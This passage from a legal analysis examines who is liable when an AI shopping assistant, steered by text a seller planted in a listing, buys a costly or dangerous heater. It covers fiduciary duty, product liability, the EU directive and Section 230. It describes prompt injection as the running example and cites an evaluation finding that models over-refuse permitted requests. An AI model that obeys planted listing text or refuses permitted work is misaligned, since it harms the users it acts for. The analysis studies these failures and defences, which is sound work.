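A fiduciary, such as a doctor or a trustee, must put another person's interests first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that these duties protect people who rely on expertise they don't have and so can't easily tell when someone is taking advantage of them. Users of shopping assistants are in a similar position, since they rarely see the products the assistant rejected. If the provider were a fiduciary, the heater's buyer could succeed in versions A and B, where ordinary negligence fails, because US courts generally allow claims against fiduciaries for purely financial loss.

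Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that some providers have already taken on a fiduciary's role. A company can do so by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user's trust, regardless of its terms of service. The argument is stronger the more the assistant is built for advice, the more personal information it collects, and the longer people use it. It applies well to someone who has used the same assistant for months and told it their preferences, but not to someone who tries a shopping bot once. Lange's argument is largely ethical, and a court would still have to accept it.

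Genasci Smith and colleagues think legislation is necessary. The duty they propose would require companies to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products or partners at the users' expense, and get consent before using shopping data for other purposes. Companies would also need the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions. But the duty would start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, so it might not cover the heater's buyer at first. They doubt private lawsuits would be enough, because users rarely notice disloyalty and usually lose little from it.

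In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would cover shopping directly. According to his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), the bill would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing reasonably foreseeable harm, or going against the user's directions. It would also require the agent to keep real-time records and give them to the user. The $140 order clearly goes against the user's directions, and the records would make that easier to prove.

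However, the provider would only have to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, so a provider with good safeguards might not be responsible for the order. The FTC would enforce the duties and could count each affected user as a separate violation. But Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, points out that the bill doesn't specify how users, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authorization. Even if the bill passes, the heater's buyer may still need another law to recover the $60.

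### Vagueness, advertising income and waiver

Critics could object that loyalty is too vague for developers to build into software or for courts to apply. Lange argues that the duties have to be open-ended because providers have so much discretion. Researchers have also made parts of these duties testable. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that negotiate for people, counts an agent as disloyal if it accepts terms worse than the user's limit. Choosing the $140 heater plainly fails that test. It is much harder to say which of two decent $80 heaters a loyal assistant would choose.

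Testing can also reveal conflicts between duties. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tested 47 scenarios and found that a model could be too cautious, refusing requests it had permission to carry out. A provider that fears liability might make its assistant refuse too often, which would also let the user down. Owens and Law are stricter about vagueness, arguing that a company's inability to ensure its agent acts for the user is a reason not to release it.

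The objection about money is harder to answer. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the AI AGENT Act's duties to strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. People who now use assistants for free could then have to pay. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform with no competitors and shows why a company might hesitate to improve its ad-supported plans. If those plans get better, customers will pay less to avoid the ads.

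Warner's proposal would let providers show ads that don't rely on tracking users, and perhaps earn commissions through affiliate links, as long as they don't put their own interests first. Owens and Law compare AI agents with real estate agents, who can't represent both a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one. A provider that earns a percentage of each sale has a somewhat similar conflict. A flat fee per purchase would reduce it, because the provider would earn the same from either heater.

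Finally, a provider might try to escape the duty by contract. Lange mentions a view among some legal scholars that fiduciary duties are just terms the parties would have agreed to had they discussed them. On that view, a provider could probably write "we owe you no duty of loyalty" into its terms. Lange instead argues that a provider whose product invites trust can't use its terms to disclaim the duty that comes with it. The AI AGENT Act would settle this for the agents it covers, because no contract could waive its duties, but the bill is still before a Senate committee.

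## Is the assistant, or what it bought, a defective product?

In version C, the heater catches fire, injures the user and does $40,000 of damage to the home. A provider that had filtered listings and tested its assistant might defeat a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care. Product liability gives the user another way to sue, because it focuses on the product rather than on how careful its maker was.

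The user has two claims against the provider. The first is that the assistant is defective, because a sentence in a listing could change what it bought. The second is that the heater is defective and the provider counts as one of its sellers. In the US, both claims matter mainly in version C, since the economic loss rule keeps most of the losses in versions A and B out of product liability law.

### Is software a product?

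US product liability law developed around physical goods. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary from 1998, defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It extends the term to other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in much the same way. Strict liability doesn't normally apply to services or information, and an AI assistant has something in common with both.

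In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher strictly liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its guide to wild mushrooms. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The judges suggested software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product. An assistant that only recommends the heater is fairly similar to the mushroom guide, but one that orders a $140 heater after the user asked for one under $80 looks more like a faulty compass.

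The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that it couldn't be strictly liable because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it, such as the lack of age checks, and not from its ideas or expressions.

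A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal. Other courts can follow the ruling if they find it persuasive, but they don't have to.

The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that online services and content are never products, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The second objection has some force when a user complains that the assistant called the wrong heater "the best", but much less when the complaint is that it placed an order over the user's limit. A court can identify that fault without judging anything the assistant wrote.

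The judge in *Garcia* also allowed a claim that Google had made a component of the app, based on allegations that Google built the underlying model and helped integrate it. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any model developer strictly liable for what other companies build with its model. Under the usual, narrower rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in the integration that made the finished product defective. In the heater case, a model that readily follows instructions in listings might count as a defective component. If the only defect was a missing price check in a start-up's shopping app, the model developer would have a good defence.

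Courts have also begun to consider a platform's features individually instead of asking whether the whole platform is a product. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, a judge in California decided in 2023 to compare the function of each disputed feature with those of physical products. Davidson and Brito, whose law firm represents plaintiffs, report in *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) that courts increasingly accept platform features as elements of product design. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds a similar pattern in generative AI cases, where claims about design and foreseeable risk have tended to survive early motions. These rulings would help the heater's buyer, who can point to a specific missing feature.

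Further rulings may come from lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed in October, along with private cases that are joining a coordinated proceeding in California. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Their examples mostly concern physical harm, though they also mention financial harm, such as from poor tax advice. A ruling on whether a chatbot that encouraged self-harm was a product might offer little guidance on an assistant that bought a heater.

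### What would a safer assistant look like?

If a court accepts that the assistant is a product, the user still has to show that its design was defective. Many US courts use a risk-utility test. Under the Restatement's version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. This is close to the negligence test, because the court again weighs risks against the burden of avoiding them. The main difference is that the court judges the design instead of the company's conduct.

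California law is more favorable to the user. A user can prove a defect by showing that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. When the case depends on risks and benefits instead, the user has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The heater's buyer could propose several alternatives:

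| Safer design | Would it have prevented the purchase? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the total with the user's limit | Yes, unless the seller had priced the heater under $80 | A few lines of code, and some needless stops over tax or delivery charges |
| Ask the user to approve every order | Perhaps; the user would see the $140 but not the fire risk | A few seconds of the user's attention each time |
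| Separate instructions from listings | Perhaps; it can block a planted command but not a false claim | More computing, and some tasks the assistant can no longer finish |
| Check for recalls and safety certificates | Only if the heater had been recalled or had no valid certificate | A database search, and lost sales for safe products with missing records |

Separating instructions from listings is the most ambitious of these. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one approach, called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a small program without access to web pages. A second model reads the untrusted pages but can't take actions, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for a system without the defence.

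CaMeL could stop a listing from making the assistant send the user's card details to a stranger, but it is less effective at preventing a bad choice of product. The second model still has to read the listings to say which heater is best, and a planted passage can influence its answer. The program would need to extract each price and discard every heater over $80 before the second model compared the rest. A provider could therefore argue that the costly part of the design adds little protection in the heater case, and that most of the protection comes from the inexpensive price check.

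Having the user approve every order may cost more than it saves. In the last section's example, fires added 0.8 cents to the expected loss per purchase. If the user spends ten seconds on each approval and values their time at $20 an hour, each approval costs about 5.6 cents, seven times as much. Asking only when an order exceeds the user's limit would cost far less, because most orders wouldn't need approval.

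With the same figures, whether the filter is worthwhile also depends on which harms a court counts. The one-cent filter was worth its cost only when the overpayments were included, but product liability law mainly covers injury and damage to other property. If a court counted only the fire damage, the filter would cost more than it saved, though including the injury might make it worthwhile again.

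The user also has to connect the missing feature to the fire. The price check is as weak a link here as in the negligence claim, because it guards only against overspending. The check for recalls and certificates fits the harm much better, because it is meant to keep dangerous goods out of the user's home. But it could miss a new heater from an unknown seller, which may not have been recalled yet and may be listed with a forged certificate.

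A provider might argue that it warned users the assistant can make mistakes. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT carried disclaimers and OpenAI had worked to reduce false output. But under the Restatement, a warning generally doesn't excuse a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design. Such a warning also seems of little use to a user whose assistant is shopping unsupervised.

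### Bills that would change the US rules

Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. A user could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective condition that made the system unreasonably dangerous. A user claiming careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

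The bill would help the heater's buyer most by including financial injury in its definition of harm. The buyer could then seek the $60 in version A or the $140 in version B without having to get around the economic loss rule. The missing price check would be direct evidence, since overspending is the harm it prevents. The strict liability claim might still fail in version A, because a court could doubt that overpaying by $60 makes an assistant "unreasonably dangerous". The careless design claim doesn't depend on that phrase, but the alternative design test depends on whether the product was "reasonably safe", which also fits a price poorly.

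Terms of service couldn't waive the user's rights under the bill or unreasonably limit the provider's liability. The user would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, so someone who bought a heater in 2026 could sue under it later.

The rules for a start-up that builds a shopping app on a rented model are less clear. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who designs or codes an AI system, so the start-up is probably the developer of its own app. If a court instead saw it as only a deployer, a company that operates someone else's system, it would generally be liable only for substantially modifying the model or intentionally misusing it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If a solvent US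 developer was in the case, the start-up could ask to be dismissed, and might then escape liability even though it is the company best placed to add a price check.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025. PolicyRisk lists Senators Peter Welch and Angus King as cosponsors since March 2026, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill still with the Senate Judiciary Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

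The SAFE AI Act is newer and has a different purpose. It would set federal safety requirements for frontier AI, with civil penalties for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

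That liability rule seems to fit a claim by a company whose computers an AI agent has broken into. The heater's buyer is the assistant's own user, so probably wouldn't count as a third party. A neighbour whose home burned in the same fire might, but would still have to show that buying a heater was an action "against" them. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would likewise make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

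Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 may offer users more protection. Stone explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* that it would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. That duty could apply to a start-up that left out a price check. For now, the heater's buyer has to rely on state law.

### Is the provider one of the heater's sellers?

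The second claim avoids the dispute about software, because a heater is plainly a product. Most US states hold a retailer strictly liable for injuries from defective goods it sells, even if it didn't make them. If the user's assistant bought the heater from a retailer that owned its stock, the user can usually sue that retailer. Some states protect retailers that had no part in the defect, but they often make an exception when the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

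The user is more likely to need the provider when an unknown business sold the heater through a marketplace. Courts have already had to decide whether Amazon counts as the seller in such cases, and they disagree:

| Case | Defective product | Who stored and shipped it | Ruling on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* (2019), under Pennsylvania law | Dog collar | The outside seller | A seller, but the full court set the ruling aside |
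| *Bolger* (2020), California | Laptop battery | Amazon | Can be strictly liable |
| *Loomis* (2021), California | Hoverboard | The outside seller | Can be strictly liable |
| *McMillan* (2021), Texas | Remote control with a button battery | Amazon | Not a seller |

Heather Oberdorf lost sight in one eye when a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back. Neither she nor Amazon could find the business that had sold the collar through its site. A panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated Amazon as a seller because it was the only company available to pay, liability would encourage it to improve safety, it was better placed than shoppers to keep dangerous goods off the market, and it could spread the cost. The full court set that decision aside and asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court for guidance, but the parties settled before the state court answered.

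In *Bolger*, a replacement battery exploded and badly burned the buyer. Amazon had stored the battery, taken payment and shipped it in an Amazon box, and the California court concluded that Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the buyer. The court in *Loomis* went further, because Amazon never touched the hoverboard in that case. Amazon had taken the order, processed the payment and kept a fee, and the court regarded this as enough of a link in the chain of distribution.

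The Texas Supreme Court took a narrower view in *McMillan*, after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote but never owned it. The court held that a company is a seller under Texas product liability law only if it held title to the product and passed that title on. The same facts could therefore produce opposite results in California and Texas.

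The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls, also brought an administrative case against Amazon in 2021 over more than 400,000 products, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors and hair dryers without protection against electric shock. Amazon argued that it only provided logistics for outside sellers. In July 2024 the commission ruled unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of goods it stored and shipped for those sellers, and therefore responsible for dealing with the hazards. The commission issued its final order in January 2025, and Amazon sued in March 2025 to overturn it.

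The commission's case is about notifying and refunding buyers, not compensating people for injuries. It also depends on Amazon physically receiving the goods. A provider that runs only a chat app never receives them, so it would have a strong argument that it isn't a distributor under this ruling, even if Amazon is.

### When the assistant chooses and pays

In all four marketplace cases, a person picked the product. An assistant that picks the heater and completes the checkout has more influence over that sale than Amazon had over the sale of the hoverboard, and without the assistant's choice, this user would never have owned this heater. A large provider could also pressure sellers by refusing to recommend products without valid safety certificates. The Oberdorf panel expected such pressure to be one of the benefits of liability.

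But choosing goods is not the same as supplying them. When a company is outside the usual chain of manufacturer, wholesaler and shop, California courts sometimes ask whether it benefited financially from the sale, whether its role was necessary to bring the product to market, and whether it had substantial influence over how the product was made or distributed. The provider in the heater case took no money from the seller, the heater was already on the market, and the provider may have no contract with the seller. A provider that earns a commission and requires merchants to follow its rules would have a weaker defense.

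The provider's best reply may be that it acted for the buyer. If a human assistant buys someone a faulty heater, nobody would call the assistant the heater's seller. The user's claims are therefore in some tension, because the claim that the provider owed them loyalty treats it as their buying agent, while the product liability claim treats it as part of the seller's operation. A US plaintiff can plead both as alternatives, but a provider would point out the contradiction.

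Google's Universal Cart and ChatGPT Wallet both leave the sale with the retailer, so the provider never owns the goods and probably wouldn't be a seller in Texas. In California, a user could cite *Loomis* and argue that the provider did much of what Amazon did, though Amazon had also collected the payment and controlled the sales channel. No reported US decision seems to have extended marketplace liability to an AI assistant that buys from someone else's store.

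Amazon is the exception because it can hold several of these roles in one purchase. If Alexa automatically buys a heater that Amazon has stored for an outside seller, a user in California can rely directly on *Bolger*. The user would need to prove only that the heater was defective and caused the harm, not that Alexa was defective or that anyone manipulated it.

### The EU's new product liability directive

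The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, a classification that US courts are still debating. Its explanatory text covers AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The directive replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that businesses place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Many assistants were available before that date, but a substantial modification can make an existing product count as new. According to the explanatory text, a software update can be such a modification.

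The directive still distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. This matches the EU Court of Justice's decision in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a severe reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If an AI assistant only recommended a purchase, its provider could compare the recommendation with that advice. The user would reply that the software malfunctioned in producing the recommendation. The provider's comparison is weak if the assistant placed the order itself.

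A product is defective under the directive if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the circumstances, including safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If planted text can take control of an assistant, that looks like a cybersecurity weakness. It is less certain that ordinary users are entitled to expect an assistant that can never be manipulated, since experts can't yet build one. A provider can also try to show that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove that defence. The defence wouldn't work well for ordinary planted instructions, because Microsoft and academic researchers had publicly described them before the directive applied.

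Providers also remain responsible after release. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, confirms that a maker could be liable if missing security updates cause damage (Prighter, *Recital 31*). So a provider that learned about a new form of planted text and failed to fix the weakness might not be able to argue that the assistant was safe at release.

### The manipulator's share

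In US negligence law, the provider can argue that the seller's trick broke the chain of causation. The directive largely removes the equivalent argument, because when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker's liability to the injured person is not reduced. The explanatory text gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The provider may have a claim against the seller under national law, but bears the risk that the seller has disappeared.

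The heater's maker could be liable too. If two businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured user can recover the full amount from either. A user who can't trace the factory that made the heater could therefore sue the assistant's provider for the whole loss, and the provider would have to look for the factory.

The user still has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the fire. The fact that someone tricked the assistant doesn't by itself prove a defect. As in the US, the provider could argue that the assistant's weakness led to the purchase but not to the fire. The directive lets national courts decide whether the weakness and the fire are closely enough connected.

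### Easier proof

European users will get help obtaining evidence that would otherwise be hard for someone like the heater's buyer to get. If a user presents a plausible claim, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs of what the assistant read and the version of the model it used. The court must protect trade secrets and order only what is necessary and proportionate. If the provider doesn't comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

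Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that the new rules include rebuttable presumptions about both the defect and its link to the damage. For example, a court presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which might include an assistant spending $140 when told to spend $80. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The provider might rebut these presumptions by rerunning the purchase without the planted text and showing that the assistant picks the same heater.

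Suppose reruns show the assistant choosing the heater in 60 of 100 attempts with the planted text and in 50 of 100 without it. An American user would probably lose on causation, since the text accounts for only 10 of the 60 purchases. A European user could start with a presumption in their favour, but the same reruns would give the provider good evidence to rebut it. The presumptions help most when the provider holds the records and the tests are inconclusive.

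### Platforms and warehouses

The directive also gives the user more businesses to sue over the heater itself. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a fulfilment company can be liable, meaning a business that handles at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching for goods it doesn't own. A company in Amazon's position in *McMillan* could therefore be liable in Europe even though it never owned the remote control.

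An online platform can also be liable, but only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by identifying a responsible business, or its own supplier, within a month of the user's request.

An assistant that shows the user one heater and one "buy" button could give the impression that its provider is the seller. A checkout that clearly names the retailer would weaken the user's argument. A chat assistant that reads other companies' stores also may not be an online platform, because under EU law platforms typically store information from their users and make it public.

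### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Inside Privacy notes that it covers property damage of any amount, while the 1985 rules had a €500 threshold. A business can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. In version C, the user could recover for the burn and the damaged home.

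The user couldn't recover the price of the heater, because damage to the defective product itself is excluded. Pure financial loss is also excluded, so the directive doesn't cover the overpayment in version A or the worthless heater in version B. The directive therefore gives users a strong claim against the provider for the rarest kind of bad purchase but none for the common ones, for which they need contract or consumer law.

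A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have narrowed this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Courts could have presumed a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. For systems outside the EU's high-risk category, probably including shopping assistants, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The user would still have had to prove fault.

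The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The debate has since reopened. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal. Recent incidents involving AI agents have increased pressure for one.

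Even the directive that did pass may not protect every user on time. All 27 member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published even a draft bill, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that progress varied widely between countries. In a country that misses the deadline, a user generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that isn't enough, the user may have to seek compensation from the state for failing to pass the law.

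## Does platform immunity protect the provider?

In the US, a provider can be careless and still have a complete defence to some claims. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what other people post. Congress wanted to reverse court decisions that made a service liable for the offensive posts it missed if it had tried to remove others. In the heater case, the provider would argue that only the seller should be liable for the listing, because the seller wrote it. The user would reply that the complaint is about what the assistant did with the listing.

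### The statute and its tests

Under Section 230, no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Two companies can therefore be responsible for the same sentence, and a service that helped write a false claim isn't protected for it. Section 230 doesn't protect the seller who planted the text either, because the seller wrote it.

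In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit applies these words as a three-part test. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. An AI assistant probably meets the first condition, because the statute's definitions cover software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content".

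For the second condition, judges look at what the defendant allegedly should have done, whatever the plaintiff calls the claim. If that would have required monitoring other people's content, Section 230 usually bars the claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The claim survived because it didn't depend on anything another user had posted.

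Courts use the material contribution test to decide whether the third condition is met. A service loses its protection if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website made people looking for rooms state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect those questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. But it protected a blank box for comments, because users decided what to write there. Courts call such a box a neutral tool, one that people can use equally well for lawful and unlawful purposes.

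Regulators can face the same defence, though it failed in *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016).

### Two rulings on one day

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California ruled on two lawsuits against Meta. Both concerned scammers who used Facebook and Instagram advertisements to push up the price of obscure Chinese shares before selling their own.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who had lost money on the shares argued that Meta helped make the advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, describes the three tools they cited. One chose an advertisement's format and placement, and another recombined the advertiser's images and text for each viewer. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to produce new text and images. When a Reuters journalist entered a line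 about making 10% a week, it added new text promising "steady weekly income" from a "proven system".

The judge held that, if the allegations were true, Meta had written some of the false statements itself, so Section 230 didn't protect it. Claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud could go ahead.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements. They argued that amplifying an illegal offer amounts to developing its content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. The judge disagreed and dismissed the case. He reasoned that the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and invent their endorsements, and that Meta's tools had only helped spread the result. The law firm Finnegan points out, however, that he let the plaintiffs amend their complaint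 and that they may be able to use *Bouck* as a guide.

An assistant that moves the $140 heater up a list resembles the algorithms in *Suddeth*, but if it writes a claim the seller never made, such as "this heater warms a large room," it resembles the AI tool in *Bouck*.

In *Bouck*, Meta also argued that an automated review couldn't have given it knowledge of the fraud. The judge found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software to do the review. A user could make the same point about an assistant that read a hidden command. But the judge relied on how obvious the fraud was, since a well-known Wall Street strategist appeared to be offering free tips and daily returns of 30% to 40%. A listing for a $140 heater looks much more ordinary, at least until someone finds the command. Tushnet also objects in a blog post that the ruling penalises a company for reviewing advertisements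 automatically rather than not at all.

### Losing immunity is not losing the case

Meta still won *Bouck* in June. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the plaintiffs lost because of their answer to Section 230. They argued that Meta had helped write the advertisements, which made their lawsuit about false statements by Meta that had led people to buy shares. A 1998 federal law bars most state-law class actions of that kind. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases against Meta for the same reason.

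That law covers securities, so it wouldn't affect a claim about a heater, but the heater's buyer could face a similar difficulty. To get past Section 230, the buyer would argue that the recommendation was the provider's own statement. The provider could reply that "the best heater for you" is an opinion, and that the economic loss rule bars a negligence claim for a $60 loss. Similarly, the website in *Roommates.com* lost its immunity, but four years later the Ninth Circuit decided that housing discrimination law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

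A contract claim may avoid both obstacles. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), another case about scam advertisements, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim but not the contract claims, as Courthouse News reported. If Meta had promised to act against the advertisements, a court could hold it to that promise. The contract claim in *Bouck* failed because Meta's terms expressed only an aspiration to fight fraud. A provider that tells users its assistant will never exceed their spending limit has made a much more definite promise, which the $140 order breaks.

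### Is AI output the provider's own content?

The argument for treating AI output as the provider's own is that a language model composes new answers, often including sentences that appear in no source, while Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute as members of Congress, have both said they don't think it protects generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick, choose, analyse or digest content. Goldman's blog similarly reads *Bouck* to mean that the statute covers text copied from a source or a user but not newly generated text.

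The argument for immunity treats the model as a tool. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, set out the argument that AI output depends on what the user puts in, and that the model works the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. Courts have long protected automated processing of other people's text. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued because the extract under a Google search result joined parts of two unrelated entries and seemed to connect him with a child abuse case. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. A provider could argue that a summary of a heater listing is just a more sophisticated extract.

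The argument for immunity is fairly good when the assistant accurately condenses what the seller wrote, but poor when the assistant adds the claim that misled the user, because the seller didn't provide that claim. Many recommendations fall between these cases. For example, the assistant may take true facts from ten listings and conclude that one heater is the best, a conclusion found in none of them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) warns companies that even an AI summary of customer reviews may count as new content, and says the courts have yet to settle the broader question.

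Companies don't always rely on the statute. Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, raised a free speech defense instead when it asked the judge to dismiss the case.

Using AI doesn't by itself remove platform immunity. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California applied that immunity to a platform that used AI to moderate posts. If an assistant's filter wrongly hides an honest seller's heater, the provider could cite that ruling if the seller sued.

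### The split over recommendation algorithms

Courts have spent longer on algorithms that select content without writing it. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their families sued because Facebook's algorithms had suggested Hamas content to users. The Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, held that arranging other people's content is part of publishing it. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result that year in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, where a man had died after buying drugs from someone he met through a website that recommended discussion groups to him. The court treated recommendations and notifications as tools for passing on what others had written.

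The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, took a different view in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, and she died trying it. The court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from the same year that treated a platform's choices about how to arrange posts as its own expression, which the First Amendment can protect. The court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were likewise its own expression, not information provided by another, so Section 230 didn't cover them.

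All three judges in *Doe 1 v. Meta* thought the Ninth Circuit had stretched Section 230 too far, but earlier decisions required them to apply it. The plaintiffs were Rohingya refugees who blamed Facebook's algorithm for spreading posts that incited violence in Myanmar. In a separate opinion, Judge Marsha Berzon compared a company that recommends content to a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". That description fits a shopping assistant quite well. Judge Ryan Nelson preferred to wait for a case about a modern, personalised algorithm, since the algorithm in this case dated from 2009. A claim about an assistant that chose a heater for one user could be such a case.

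According to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request. Courts in California are still following *Dyroff*. On 3 November, the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), which doesn't set a precedent, rejected the argument that *Moody* had overruled *Dyroff*.

The heater's buyer might not benefit from *Anderson* even in Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit stressed that TikTok had shown the girl the videos without her specifically asking for them. If she had found them by searching, it said, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. The heater's buyer did ask for a heater, but for one under $80, and the assistant promoted one that cost $140.

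### Four things the assistant might do

How far Section 230 protects the provider depends on what the assistant did and, for rankings, on where the user sues. The table gives the likely answers in federal courts.

| What the assistant does | Protected in California? | Protected in Pennsylvania? |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the listing word for word | Yes | Very probably |
| Ranks the $140 heater first | Probably | Uncertain |
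| Writes a recommendation | Probably not for claims it added | Probably not for claims it added |
| Buys the heater | Probably not | Probably not |

Section 230 most clearly protects a service when it shows a listing. In most US courts, the protection continues even after someone tells the service that the listing is false. The user would have to sue the seller instead.

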